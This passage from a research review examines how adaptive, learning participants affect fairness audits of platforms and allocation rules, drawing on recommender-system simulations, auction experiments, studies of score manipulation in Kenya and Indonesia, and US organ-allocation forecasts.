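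Adding publishers slowed convergence, and adding dimensions slowed it far more. Increasing the variety of searches sped it up, apparently because publishers could each concentrate on the searches nearest to their preferred page. Adding publishers also made users worse off, because each publisher had a smaller chance of ranking first and so stayed closer to the page it preferred.

In separate runs, the publishers' regret changed little after the first 100 rounds, which is about two years for a site that rewrites its pages weekly. An auditor could also accept a much looser tolerance than 0.0001. With total regret no longer growing, the bound reaches 0.01 in a hundredth of the rounds it needs to reach 0.0001.

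Publishers may not all keep learning for that long, though. Some will stop paying for search-engine consultants before others. Madmon and colleagues extend their guarantee to this case, but the guarantee weakens quickly. With λ = 0.5, a publisher that settles on its average page after 80 of 100 rounds can raise the bound by as much as 0.3, when the most any publisher can earn is 1.

The theorem also leaves out *softmax*, a popular type of ranking rule that uses g(d) = e^(−βd) and isn't concave. When Madmon and colleagues simulated it, the publishers' pages did settle. But in many runs regret kept growing in proportion to time, so some publisher would have earned more with a different page all along. An auditor who sees stable content therefore can't assume that providers have reached an equilibrium.

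### Creators competing for recommendations

On a video site, creators usually see only how their own videos did. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023) allow for this limited feedback in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* Their platform shows each user the K most relevant items. The user picks the one with the highest sum of relevance and a random term for moods and tastes the platform can't predict. Creators are paid in proportion to how much users enjoy the items they pick.

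Yao and colleagues compare the highest total user welfare that any choice of content could produce with the lowest in any coarse correlated equilibrium. They prove that the ratio is always below 2, so users lose less than half of the possible welfare when creators compete. The bound on the ratio is lower when users see more items or are less predictable. With predictable users, the bound is 2 for one recommendation and 1.84 for five. With less predictable users, it is 1.52 for five recommendations, which means a loss of at most 34 percent.

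For no-regret creators the bound has an extra term, which disappears as their regret falls to zero. The creators' choices never have to settle.

The simulated losses were mostly well below the bound. In one experiment, creators chose among films from the MovieLens dataset, which has ratings from 6,040 users. They learned for 1,000 rounds using a version of Hedge in which each creator sees only their own results. With five creators and five recommendations per user, the loss was about 9 percent when creators tried a random film 10 percent of the time, and 34 percent when they did so 0.3 percent of the time. With 100 creators, it was about 2 percent at either rate. These figures may be slightly too low, because the researchers could only approximate the best possible welfare.

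The guarantee depends on the platform paying creators for users' enjoyment. If it pays them for exposure, the ratio can be arbitrarily large. In Yao and colleagues' example, one group of users will watch anything but never enjoy it much, and another group wants something that only a few specialists can make. When the platform pays only for exposure, the specialists also make mediocre videos for the first group.

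Like the guarantee for first-price auctions, this one covers only total welfare, so it doesn't protect any particular group. Suppose 75 users want sports videos, 25 want travel videos, and each sees one recommendation. Two creators make one video each, and a user values a video at 1 if it's the kind they want and at 0 otherwise. At first, one creator makes a sports video and the other makes a travel video.

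| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Sports fans who get what they want | 100% | 100% |
| Travel fans who get what they want | 100% | 0% |
| Earnings of the two creators | 75 and 25 | 37.5 and 37.5 |
| Total user welfare | 100 | 75 |

The travel creator switches because half of the sports audience is worth more than the whole travel audience. Sports is the better choice whatever the other creator does, so any no-regret learners will end up there. The ratio is 100/75 = 1.33, well within the guarantee, although travel fans now get nothing they want. Whether the audit finds a larger or smaller gap after adaptation also depends on whom the auditor compares, because the gap between creators closes while one opens between users.

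The MovieLens simulations show signs of the same pattern. Creators made more drama, the most popular genre, than was best for users as a whole. The skew was smaller with more creators or more exploration. Yao and colleagues didn't report welfare for separate groups of users or creators, so the size of any fairness gap is unknown.

### Fair treatment and stable content

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, make fairness a requirement from the start and ask whether it is compatible with stability. They call a system fair if it meets four conditions:

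- It never shows a user an item with no value to that user.
- It shows two items equally often if the user likes them equally.
- What it shows one user doesn't depend on which other users are present.
- It shows the user's favourite item more often than any other.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no system that always shows something can be both fair and stable, where stable means that a Nash equilibrium always exists in which each provider sticks to one item. Their proof uses two providers, three items and three users whose tastes form a cycle. If each user sees their favourite of the two items on offer, item 2 attracts two of the three users against item 1, item 3 does so against item 2, and item 1 does so against item 3, so the provider that is behind can always gain by switching.

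Like the couriers who took turns, two providers who never stop switching content can still come out equal on average. If both are no-regret learners, each averages 1.5 of the three users in the long run, but users would see the content keep changing.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz make content stable by letting the system sometimes show nothing. Their *Shapley mediator* draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks at random among the items whose value to the user is at least that high. If there are none, it shows nothing. For example, two items worth 0.8 and 0.9 appear 40 and 50 percent of the time, and the user sees neither the other 10 percent. Under this rule, providers who keep switching, one at a time, to items that are better for them always reach an equilibrium. It is also the only fair and stable rule that shows something with probability equal to the value of the user's favourite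 item.

Users can still lose an arbitrarily large share of the possible benefit, though the same is true if the system always shows their favourite. But when the system shows advertisements in an app that users would rather see without them, users get at least a quarter of the maximum benefit.

The four conditions apply to items, so a system could meet all of them and an auditor could still find a large gap between groups. If users value one group's items at 0.9 and another's at 0.3, perhaps because of prejudice, a user choosing between one item from each would see the first group's item 75 percent of the time and the second group's 15 percent.

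### Service providers with biased ratings

Biased ratings can also change how hard providers work. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) models a service platform with 20 providers from a marginalised group and 20 from a dominant one. Each provider chooses high or low effort. A job pays 1.2 and high effort costs 1, so a provider keeps 0.2 per job with high effort and 1.2 with low effort. High effort therefore earns more only if it brings more than six times as many jobs.

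Users rate each provider Good or Bad after every job, and only the latest rating counts. Low effort always earns a Bad rating and high effort earns a Good one, except that users wrongly rate a marginalised provider's high-effort work Bad with probability ε. If ε is 0.3, a marginalised provider who works hard has a Good rating 70 percent of the time.

The bias raises the reward that a marginalised provider needs. Suppose a Good rating brings R times as many jobs as a Bad one. High effort pays for a dominant provider if R is above 6. For a marginalised provider it pays if

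0.7 × R + 0.3 > 6

which means that R must be above 8.1. If a Good rating brings seven times as many jobs, only the dominant group will work hard.

In one of Smit and Santos's simulations, users see ten providers and the platform reserves five of those places for people with Good ratings. Marginalised providers end up doing worse work because the platform and its users have made good work unprofitable for them. When the platform reserves all ten places, marginalised providers and the others both mostly work hard. An auditor who arrived after the first platform had settled would see marginalised providers doing worse work and might conclude that they deserved their low ratings.

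Once both groups work hard, promoting highly rated providers further helps users but harms the marginalised group. If all 40 providers work hard and ε is 0.3, about 34 have Good ratings at any time, of whom 14 are marginalised. A platform that showed only these 34 would give the marginalised group 70 percent as many jobs as the dominant group. In the simulations, the user's chance of getting a hard-working provider kept rising as more places were reserved for Good ratings, but the ratio of the two groups' average payoffs peaked at a smaller number of reserved places and then fell.

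The platform can avoid most of this trade-off by reserving some of those places for marginalised providers with Good ratings. In lists of 20 shown to users who paid close attention to ratings, reserving 3 places was fairest when ε was 0.15, and reserving 9 was fairest when it was 0.5. Users lost almost nothing, because they still saw as many well-rated providers as before. They lost more when ratings were only slightly biased and the platform reserved very many places, because the dominant group then had little reason to work hard.

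A platform that misjudges ε may reserve too few or too many places. Smit and Santos tested a platform that knew only a range for ε. Even when the range was 0.7 wide, reserving the number of places with the best worst-case result was fairer than reserving none.

The providers in this model aren't no-regret learners. They follow an evolutionary process in which one provider at a time compares itself with a random member of its own group and may copy that provider's effort level. If the other's payoff is higher by Δ, the chance of copying is

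1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β is the strength of selection. When βΔ is 1, a provider copies a better-off colleague 73 percent of the time, but would also copy one who was worse off by the same amount 27 percent of the time. In one step out of 40, the provider whose turn it is switches at random. These error rates never fall, so average regret doesn't have to tend to zero.

This limits comparison with the work on publishers and creators. The evolutionary model predicts one long-run pattern, including how often each combination of effort levels occurs, whereas no-regret theory gives a set of CCEs that may not contain that pattern. The thresholds of 6 and 8.1 follow from the payoffs alone, so they don't depend on the learning process. But the fairness gap and the best number of reserved places could both be different with no-regret learners.

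### Group fairness before and after adaptation

No published simulation appears to measure a fairness gap between groups before and after participants adapt by no-regret learning. *Fair ranking* (2022), a research review, called for simulations of the long-term effects of fairness interventions. It noted that earlier simulations of the long-term effects of recommender systems and search engines did not address fairness.

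*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) proposes the audit method closest to one run after providers have adapted. Platforms would simulate creators' responses before launching an algorithm, because ordinary experiments can't measure those responses well. A platform can't easily try a new algorithm on half of its creators without also limiting which users see their work, and creators take time to respond.

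Hron and colleagues trained two types of recommender on film ratings and music listening data. They let 10 or 100 simulated creators adjust their content step by step to win more exposure, and compared the result with the original content. In the film data, where 71 percent of users are men, more detailed models (50 dimensions instead of 3) led creators to make content that suited men better than women. One type of recommender consistently produced more of this bias than the other. In the music data, more detailed models moved content towards what male artists typically make.

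The simulated creators had no gender and were all equally skilled, so the music results don't show how much male and female artists would earn. The creators also aren't known to have low regret, because they stop when no *small* change to their content would help, even if a completely different item would do better. The platform in this model uses softmax, and Madmon and colleagues found that under this type of rule publishers settled but their regret kept growing.

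The table compares this audit with the other simulations that come closest.

| Simulation | Groups compared | Fairness gap measured | How participants adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madmon and colleagues | None | No | No-regret learning |
| Yao and colleagues | None | No | No-regret learning |
| Smit and Santos | Marginalised and dominant providers | In the long run | Imitation |
| Hron and colleagues | Men and women | Before and after | Small improvements |
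| Michailidis and colleagues | Commuters by origin | Throughout learning | Q-learning |
| Alhanouti and Naghizadeh | Loan applicants by race | Before and after | Immediate best response |

These features don't look hard to combine. For example, researchers could split Madmon and colleagues' publishers into two groups with different preferred pages and record each group's traffic in every round.

### How far an auditor can rely on a simulated platform

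An auditor who ran such a simulation would still have to justify its assumptions. In the example with publishers A and B, the size of the final gap depends on λ, which the auditor would have to estimate from how much real publishers change their pages. The publishers simulated by Madmon and colleagues also learn exactly how each small change to their page would affect their payoff. Real publishers have to guess, so they would probably need more rounds to adapt.

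The simulated platforms are also small and closed. Most of Madmon and colleagues' simulations have three publishers and three dimensions, while Yao and colleagues' film model has 32 dimensions. Smit and Santos keep the number of providers constant, but on a real platform the lowest earners may leave, which could raise their group's average earnings even if nobody earned more. In all three studies, users' tastes stay the same however the content or service changes.

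Who learns also matters. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a lending simulation, the lender learns by trial and error while the population reacts to its decisions. When the lender's goals included equal true positive rates, between a fifth and a quarter of each group never received a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access fell throughout the simulation. The lender avoided both problems when it had a goal based on what happened to borrowers afterwards. *Simulating Eutopia* describes its simulator as a test-bed and warns against treating it as a universal recipe.

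Leaving adaptation out is also an assumption. *Equity by Design?* (Seputis, Timans and Verma, 2026) calculates how much benefit users lose when producers are guaranteed a minimum amount of exposure, with producers' items held fixed. The loss was close to zero when each user saw one recommendation, but 15 to 25 percent when each saw ten. Producers who are sure of an audience might put less effort into relevance, as publishers did under Madmon and colleagues' more equal rules, and users would then lose more. Producers might also use the security to serve neglected tastes, which could reduce the loss.

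Simulation results are hardest to trust when nobody has compared them with real behaviour. She and colleagues took their simulation settings from earlier studies and checked the results against earlier analyses. They call the method a "what-if" analysis. Hron and colleagues say their model of creators is hard to test because researchers lack access to private platforms. Simulations of organ transplants are easier to check because records show what happened after the rules changed.

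Until someone makes similar checks for online platforms, an auditor can use simulations to look for ways a rule might fail and to test whether its advantage holds under different assumptions about learning. In the A and B example, the square-root rule's advantage falls from 0.19 in the static case to 0.02 at equilibrium. An auditor who found a similar drop under several learning methods and a plausible range of λ would have good reason to doubt the static result, even without knowing the exact gap that real publishers would reach.

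## Experiments and auction data: do people learn as the model assumes?

Researchers program simulated publishers to have low regret, but finding out whether people have low regret is harder. Calculating someone's regret requires knowing what each result was worth to that person. Records of real markets seldom show these values, but researchers can set them in a laboratory.

### Bidders in a laboratory

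*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2018) measured the regret of 120 people who played advertisers on a search page. Each group of five competed for five positions in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes. The top position had a 38 percent chance of a click and the bottom one 2 percent. The researchers randomly assigned the five players different values per click, from 21 to 45 coins, and players could change their bids at any time.

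Half the groups knew their values, and the other half had to work them out from their earnings. The experiment also compared two payment rules. Bidding your true value is always best under the VCG rule, but the best bid depends on what rivals bid under the generalised second-price rule, which is common in search advertising.

Regret fell fastest at the beginning and levelled off by about halfway through the game. In the second half, players still lost 10 to 20 percent of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, depending on the payment rule and on whether they knew their values. They also changed their bids more often as the game went on, even when they knew their values and truthful bidding was best. Yet by the end the auctions achieved roughly 90 to 95 percent of the maximum total welfare.

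So people did learn, but their regret didn't reach zero in 25 minutes. The experiment can't show whether it would have after weeks of practice.

Losses differed greatly between players, which the averages don't show. Players with the highest value per click lost less than 6 percent, while those with the lowest lost more than 50 percent. Education or skill can't explain this, because the researchers assigned the values at random. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players got frustrated with repeatedly getting the worst position, even though it was the right one for them, and overbid in the hope of winning a better one.

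No-regret guarantees can be too loose to rule out a loss like this. If everyone bids truthfully under VCG, the highest-value player earns 6.3 coins per auction and the lowest-value player earns 0.42. If both used Hedge to choose among 60 possible bids, the bound from the section on learning speed would limit their regret after 1,500 auctions to about 10 percent of the payoff range. That range is at least 17 coins for the highest-value player and 8 for the lowest, because each could get the top position for nothing. The guarantee therefore allows the first player to lose about 1.8 coins per auction, or 28 percent of her 6.3, and the second to lose 0.8, about twice what she would earn in equilibrium.

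An auditor who sets the same tolerance for everyone, as a share of the payoff range, would therefore hardly test the lowest earners. The result also depends on whether the auditor measures the earnings gap as a ratio or a difference. If the lowest-value player lost half of her 0.42 coins, the ratio between the two players' earnings would double from 15 to 30, but the difference would grow by only 0.2 coins.

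### What the remaining regret does to a prediction

In the earlier two-driver game, a static audit found a gap of 2 rides in A's favour, and no-regret learning limited the gap to between −1 and +1. The table shows how that range changes if the drivers learn no better than the bidders. Each loss is a percentage of what the driver would have earned by always working in the better zone.

| Largest loss for A | Largest loss for B | Possible average gap |
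|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −1 to +1 |
| 10% | 10% | −1 to +1.29 |
| 20% | 20% | −1 to +1.52 |
| 6% | 50% | −1 to +1.80 |

With equal losses of 10 or 20 percent, the prediction is weaker but still rules out the audited gap. With losses as unequal as those of the highest- and lowest-value bidders, the gap could stay close to 2. In that case, B would often stay in the busy zone, where A gets most of the rides, and earn about half of what the quiet zone offers.

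### Inferring what advertisers want

Outside the laboratory, a search engine sees an advertiser's bids but not what a click is worth to her. Economists usually assume that the bids form a Nash equilibrium and work backwards to the values that would explain them. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that the advertiser's regret is small. If it is at most ε per auction, then for every other fixed bid she could have made,

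value per click × extra clicks − extra cost ≤ ε

where the extra clicks and cost are averages per auction, and are negative for a lower bid.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 0.02 more clicks per auction and cost 8 cents more. If she has no regret, a click is worth at most 8/0.02 = 400 cents to her. Suppose also that a lower bid would have lost her 0.03 clicks and saved 9 cents. A click must then be worth at least 9/0.03 = 300 cents. If her regret could be as high as 1 cent per auction, the range widens from 300–400 cents to 267–450 cents.

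Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to one week of data from nine advertising accounts in the same industry on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Each account contained many listings with separate bids. For each listing, the researchers found the value per click that minimized the advertiser's percentage loss. This loss was practically zero in almost 30 percent of listings and spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40 percent in the rest. The average across all listings was therefore about 14 percent, similar to the laboratory result.

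The true losses may be larger, since the method uses whichever value makes the advertiser look most successful. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret on a listing as a sign that the advertiser was still learning. Nisan and Noti's experiment suggests that some of these advertisers instead had low values compared with their rivals and would have kept losing money however long they played.

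In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2018), Nisan and Noti relax the assumption further. They assume that people are more likely to behave in ways that give low regret, but don't require them to minimise it. Instead of choosing the single value with the lowest regret, they average all possible values v with weights that fall as regret rises:

estimate = Σ v × e^(−λ × regret(v)) ÷ Σ e^(−λ × regret(v))

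A higher λ means that people avoid regret more reliably. As λ grows, the estimate approaches the value with the lowest regret.

They demonstrate this with a two-player game in which they hid one of the payoffs from themselves and tried to infer it from how people had played. Assuming an equilibrium gave an estimate of 13.7, and minimising regret gave 13. But regret rose steeply above 13 and slowly below it, so lower payoffs were nearly as plausible as 13, but higher ones were not. With λ = 3, the weighted average was 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10.

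The table gives the average error of each method across 108 sessions of such games and the 24 auction sessions.

| Data | Assuming equilibrium | Minimising regret | Quantal regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player games | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| VCG auctions (coins) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Second-price auctions (coins) | 7.7 or 8.0 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

Second-price auctions have two figures because Nisan and Noti tested two equilibrium methods. An auditor could forecast fairness gaps by giving outcomes less weight the more regret they involve, instead of excluding everything outside a fixed range. But these experiments tested this weighting only for inferring payoffs, and the auditor would still need a reasonable value of λ.

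### Predicting the next bid

An auditor also needs to know what people will do next. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested whether a no-regret model can forecast this. They used two weeks of Bing data covering thousands of advertisers and 13 popular keywords. They first estimated each advertiser's value per click by quantal regret, and then assumed that she adjusts her bid every hour by the rule

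next bid = current bid + η × slope of her profit at the current bid

If a slightly higher bid would have earned the bidder more, she raises her next bid. The step size η, estimated from her past bids, determines by how much. This method, *online gradient descent*, guarantees low regret when profit is a concave function of the bid.

In the first test, the researchers fitted each method to the first 90 percent of an advertiser's bids and forecast the rest. In the second, they tested how well the methods forecast bids when conditions change. They picked 762 days on which an advertiser bid significantly more in the daytime than at night, fitted the methods to the night-time bids only, and forecast the daytime ones. The table gives average errors as a percentage of the actual bid.

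| Method | Stable conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Random forest (machine learning) | 10.4 | 20.3 |
| Prophet (machine learning) | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Best response to the previous hour | 27.4 | 19.7 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because forecasts covered about 20 hours on average in the first test and 12 in the second. In stable conditions, the best machine-learning method was slightly more accurate than gradient descent over the whole period. For forecasts one hour ahead, gradient descent tied for best at 8 percent. When conditions changed, gradient descent was the most accurate. The machine-learning forecasts stayed close to the night-time bids.

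For an auditor, the most useful result may be that best response performed poorly in stable conditions. Advertisers moved gradually towards better bids instead of jumping to the best one. An auditor who assumes an immediate best response, as models of strategic applicants do, may get the direction right but expect the change too soon.

The second test still falls short of forecasting how people would respond to a new allocation rule, because the auction's rules stayed the same and only the time of day changed. The gradient method also received up-to-date information on how clicks and costs would have varied with the bid in each past hour. This information accounts for much of the method's advantage, since a neural network that received similar information did almost as well. An auditor working before a launch would not have it and would need to forecast it too.

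Advertisers may also want something other than profit. When Noti and Syrgkanis allowed for advertisers who aim for a particular level of visibility, the median error in the first test fell from 9.3 to 7.8 percent. Some of what looks like regret may therefore be profit that advertisers willingly give up for visibility.

A platform can't easily avoid these difficulties by experimenting. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues at Google, 2019) explains that companies usually evaluate a new auction rule by simulating it with existing bids or by trying it on at most 1 percent of auctions. The simulation holds bids fixed, so it can't show adaptation. In the trial, a rule that raised costs by 10 percent in 1 percent of auctions would raise an advertiser's total costs by about 0.1 percent, which is too little to notice, so a fairness audit of the trial would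 also miss adaptation. The paper proposes an algorithm that predicts a low-regret agent's choices from its past behaviour, but doesn't test it on data.

### Phone users in Kenya

People who apply for loans or benefits have much less practice than advertisers, who bid in auctions all day with money at stake in each one. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested whether such people respond to a scoring rule at all. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how people used their phones, but not the content of calls or messages. The app worked like those that many Kenyan lenders use to score borrowers.

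Each week, the app offered participants a randomly chosen challenge. Some challenges paid for a single behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text sent. The researchers used these to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Other challenges paid up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the participant as, for example, a high earner. Some participants saw only the goal, while others also saw the formula and could use sliders to calculate what different behaviour would pay.

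Participants responded strongly to simple rewards. In an online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the current version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate that people can manipulate the number of texts they send far more easily than the number of calls they make. By their model, a reward of one US cent per action would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week but make only 2 more calls.

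Knowing the formula made a difference when the goal was to look like a high earner. The formula rewarded making more calls and sending fewer texts. Participants who didn't see it tended to do the opposite, making about 7 fewer calls and sending 14 more texts than usual. Those who saw it made about 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts. None of these four changes is statistically significant on its own.

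The effect on accuracy is clearer. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren and colleagues, 2025) reports that revealing the formula made an ordinary scoring rule perform 23 percent worse. Revealing a second rule, which was designed for how people were expected to respond and relied less on texts, reduced performance by only 9.3 percent. This is good evidence that a designer can usefully predict adaptation, although the comparison rests on only a few hundred person-weeks of data.

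The experiment doesn't show that people learn by minimising regret. Participants changed their behaviour within a week because the researchers told them the formula and had already discussed with them how they could respond to it. The challenge usually changed every week, so they had little chance to learn by repetition. Even someone who faced the same challenge for all 16 weeks would have had only 16 rounds, compared with the 277 in the earlier example of a Hedge guarantee.

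Björkegren and colleagues also estimated how easily different people could manipulate their scores. Those who reported better technical skills found it about 10 percent easier. Differences between individuals were much larger. People at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, though that figure depends on how strongly they corrected for noise in the individual estimates. In their model, the rise in score is proportional to this ability, so under the same formula a person at the 90th percentile would gain 2.5 times as many points as one at the 10th, even if both started with the same score.

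### Households in Indonesia

Governments often keep their formulas secret. Indonesia decides who qualifies for aid using a *proxy-means test*, which estimates a household's income from its possessions and housing. Every three or four years, officials visit about 25 million households to collect this information. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) used the 2015 census to test whether people avoid owning things that might count against them.

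With the government's help, the researchers varied two questions at random across all 34 provinces. Households got one question about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and another about either mobile phone SIM cards or toilets. The researchers then looked at a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, which the government doesn't use to allocate aid.

Six months later, households in provinces with the television question were 15 percent less likely to report owning one. A year after that, the difference had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect. Sales records showed no fall in television purchases, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that misreporting accounted for at least 96 percent of the decline in reported ownership.

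The formula never used the new questions, so the households had adapted to a rule that didn't exist. They couldn't have learned this from experience, because at one census every three years, 277 rounds would take more than 800 years. They acted on a guess about the formula, and a no-regret model can't predict what people will guess.

The experiment also shows that adaptation can distort an auditor's data. An auditor who used the 2016 survey to check whether aid reached the poor would have classified some television owners as poorer than they were. Even a survey unconnected to the allocation system can be distorted if respondents suspect a connection. Independent records, such as the sales figures here, are a useful check on survey answers.

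### Listeners who train their recommendations

Users of recommendation systems get feedback much more often, and many try to influence what they see. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, using a music player they built for a laboratory experiment. They varied what participants knew about the recommendation algorithm and how much their actions affected later results. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to keep the platform from recommending too much of it.

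This makes it harder to audit exposure. If an auditor infers relevance from clicks, a singer whose fans avoid clicking will appear less relevant than she is, and a system that shows her less often may look fair. If one group's fans avoid clicking more than another's, the error will bias comparisons between the groups.

Ordinary regret is also a poor measure of this behaviour, because skipping a song today changes what the platform recommends later. The survey is therefore evidence that people adapt, but not that they adapt as no-regret learners.

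### Software, and groups that learn at different speeds

Software that acts for users or sellers could make adaptation much faster, because it can revise its choices far more often than a person would. If mostly large firms have the software, they could keep an advantage for years over small firms that change prices by hand every week, even under a rule that would treat both equally once everyone had learned it.

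Frequent bid changes don't guarantee low regret, however. Nekipelov and colleagues chose their nine accounts because the advertisers changed bids up to several times an hour, which suggests they used bidding software. Most of the listings still had substantial regret. AI agents should be easier to test than people. An auditor can tell an agent what to aim for, run it through thousands of rounds, and calculate its regret directly. The result would apply only to that task and those opponents, so the auditor would need to repeat the test when either changed.

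Regret can also differ between groups for reasons unrelated to software. The lowest-value bidders did badly because of the position they were in, and some Kenyan participants were better than others at changing their scores. In the simulated transport networks of Michailidis and colleagues, the group that learned faster kept its advantage to the end.

An equilibrium evaluation that assumes everyone learns equally well would miss this kind of unfairness. Suppose two groups of drivers could each earn 100 a day with the best fixed choice of zone. If one group loses 6 percent of that through regret and the other loses 50 percent, they earn 94 and 50, a gap of 44 that the evaluation would report as zero.

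A static audit would find the gap but not explain it. To explain it, the auditor would have to estimate each group's regret, using records of what other choices would have paid. Bing already calculates such figures for its advertisers. If the slower group's regret is falling, the gap may close without a change to the rule. If that regret has levelled off, as it did for the lowest-value bidders, waiting probably won't help, and the platform could try showing drivers what each zone pays before changing how it allocates rides.

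## Organ allocation: forecasts that held behaviour fixed

Officials in the United States simulate new rules for allocating donor organs before adopting them, and a national registry records what happens afterwards, so researchers can check the forecasts.

The participants who adapt are mainly hospitals. A transplant centre decides which patients to put on the waiting list, how to treat them while they wait, and which organs to accept for them. Regional organ procurement organisations recover organs from deceased donors and offer them to the centres. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the ranking rules, and its contractor, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), matches organs with patients.

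### How the ranking and the simulators work

When an organ becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients. For livers, the ranking uses a score based on laboratory tests; for lungs, a score that puts medical criteria ahead of waiting time; and for hearts, tiers of urgency. Distance from the donor also counts. The procurement organisation offers the organ to the first patient's centre and moves down the list if the centre declines. Centres routinely refuse offers. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, a position paper by Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026), reports that heart centres accept fewer than 1 percent of them. A forecast therefore depends heavily on how it handles refusals.

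The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a government contractor, builds the official simulators. Lehr, Skeans and Valapour (2020), in *Validating thoracic simulated allocation model predictions for impact of broader geographic sharing*, describe the one for lungs and hearts, which works roughly like this:

1. Load the real donors and patients from a past period.
2. Take each donor in turn and rank the patients by the rule under test.
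3. Offer the organ down the list, using a statistical model of past decisions to determine whether each centre accepts.
4. Count each acceptance as a transplant and predict how long the recipient survives. Patients who never accept an organ can die waiting.
5. Repeat ten times with the donors in a different random order, and compare the averages with those for the old rule.

These forecasts are static audits of a ranking rule that hasn't taken effect. They change only the rule and assume that centres list the same patients, treat them the same way and accept organs according to the same model, much as an advertising company might test a new auction rule on existing bids.

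### What happened to the forecasts

In November 2017, after a court order, the OPTN began offering lungs first within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital instead of within the donor's local service area. The simulator forecast that the overall transplant rate would barely change, falling from 137.5 to 137.0 per 100 patient-years of waiting. The actual rate also changed little, from 206.9 in the year before the new policy to 202.5 in the year after.

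The real rates were about 50 percent higher than forecast, but there are good explanations other than centres responding to the rule. The simulator used records from 2009 to 2011. By 2018 the number of lung donors had grown by 41 percent, and the share of candidates aged 65 or over had risen from 18 to 31 percent. Most of this growth came before the rule changed, so comparing the year before the change with the year after removes much of the growth's influence.

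The forecasts for particular groups were less accurate. The simulator predicted slightly more transplants for patients with restrictive diseases such as pulmonary fibrosis and slightly fewer for those with obstructive disease, but neither change occurred. It also did not predict a fall in the transplant rate at the smallest centres, though these had only 152 candidates. Skeans, Pyke and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation vs. Reality*, examined the first eight months. The simulator had predicted that patients with urgency scores of 40 or more would have 5 to 12 times the transplant rate of those scoring from 30 to 35. The actual rate was 2 to 8 times as high.

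A fairness audit depends on these group differences. Lehr and colleagues compared patients by diagnosis, urgency and size of centre, but not by race or sex. The overall forecast was also easy to get right, since any model in which the rule hardly mattered would have done so.

The kidney forecasts did cover race. A new kidney allocation system took effect on 4 December 2014. *Projection versus Reality* (Gustafson, Israni and colleagues, 2016) compared its first nine months with the simulator's projections.

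| Recipients | Projected increase in transplants | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 1% | nearly 6% |
| Hispanic | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Immune system likely to reject almost any donor's kidney | 2% | 9% |
| Blood type B | 5% | 0.5% |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 5% | 4% |

All five projections had the right direction, but the gain for Black patients was almost six times as large as projected. Gustafson and colleagues attribute such errors to the simulator's reliance on old data and its inability to predict how centres would change the way they list patients and accept organs, but they don't measure how much each contributed. The nine months may also include a temporary surge, as patients whom the old rules had passed over reached the top of the list.

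The liver simulator tends to err the other way. *Assessing LSAM's ability to account for changes in organ donation* (Blandon, Karp and colleagues, 2024) reports that the simulator predicts the direction of changes but often overstates their size, partly because its users hold donation and centre behaviour fixed. An auditor therefore can't correct such forecasts by scaling them all up or all down.

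Blandon and colleagues varied both the number of donors and centres' willingness to accept organs, and found that the number of donors affected transplants and deaths much more. The comparison depends on how far they varied each input, but it is a good reason not to attribute every failed forecast to behaviour.

Modelling decisions in more detail can make simulations more accurate. *simKAP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) simulates kidney allocation using Australian records of 7,740 patients. In almost all scenarios, it came closest to the real allocations when it included both a changing waiting list and a model of how patients and doctors decide on an offer. But it reproduced decisions made under the existing rule, and a new rule could change how people decide.

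### The case for holding behaviour fixed

The simulators' defenders say that critics misread the results. *Principles for simulating the organ allocation system* (Wood, Weaver and colleagues, 2024) explains that the simulations estimate what would have happened in a past period under a different allocation rule, not what will happen in the future. They hold everything else fixed because nobody can reliably predict new technology, future patients or acceptance habits, and because if several things changed at once, readers couldn't tell which had produced a result.

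Wood and colleagues also object to how Blandon and colleagues modelled change. That study added donors without raising their average age, although recent donors are older, and adjusted acceptance without justifying the size of the adjustment. Wood and colleagues would estimate acceptance from recent data and compare any assumed change in behaviour with the changes that followed earlier reforms.

This is good advice. A run with fixed behaviour isolates the effect of the ranking itself, which an auditor can subtract from the real outcome to estimate the effect of everything else. But it doesn't quite answer its defenders' question, because centres would also have responded to a different rule in the past.

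### The 2018 heart policy

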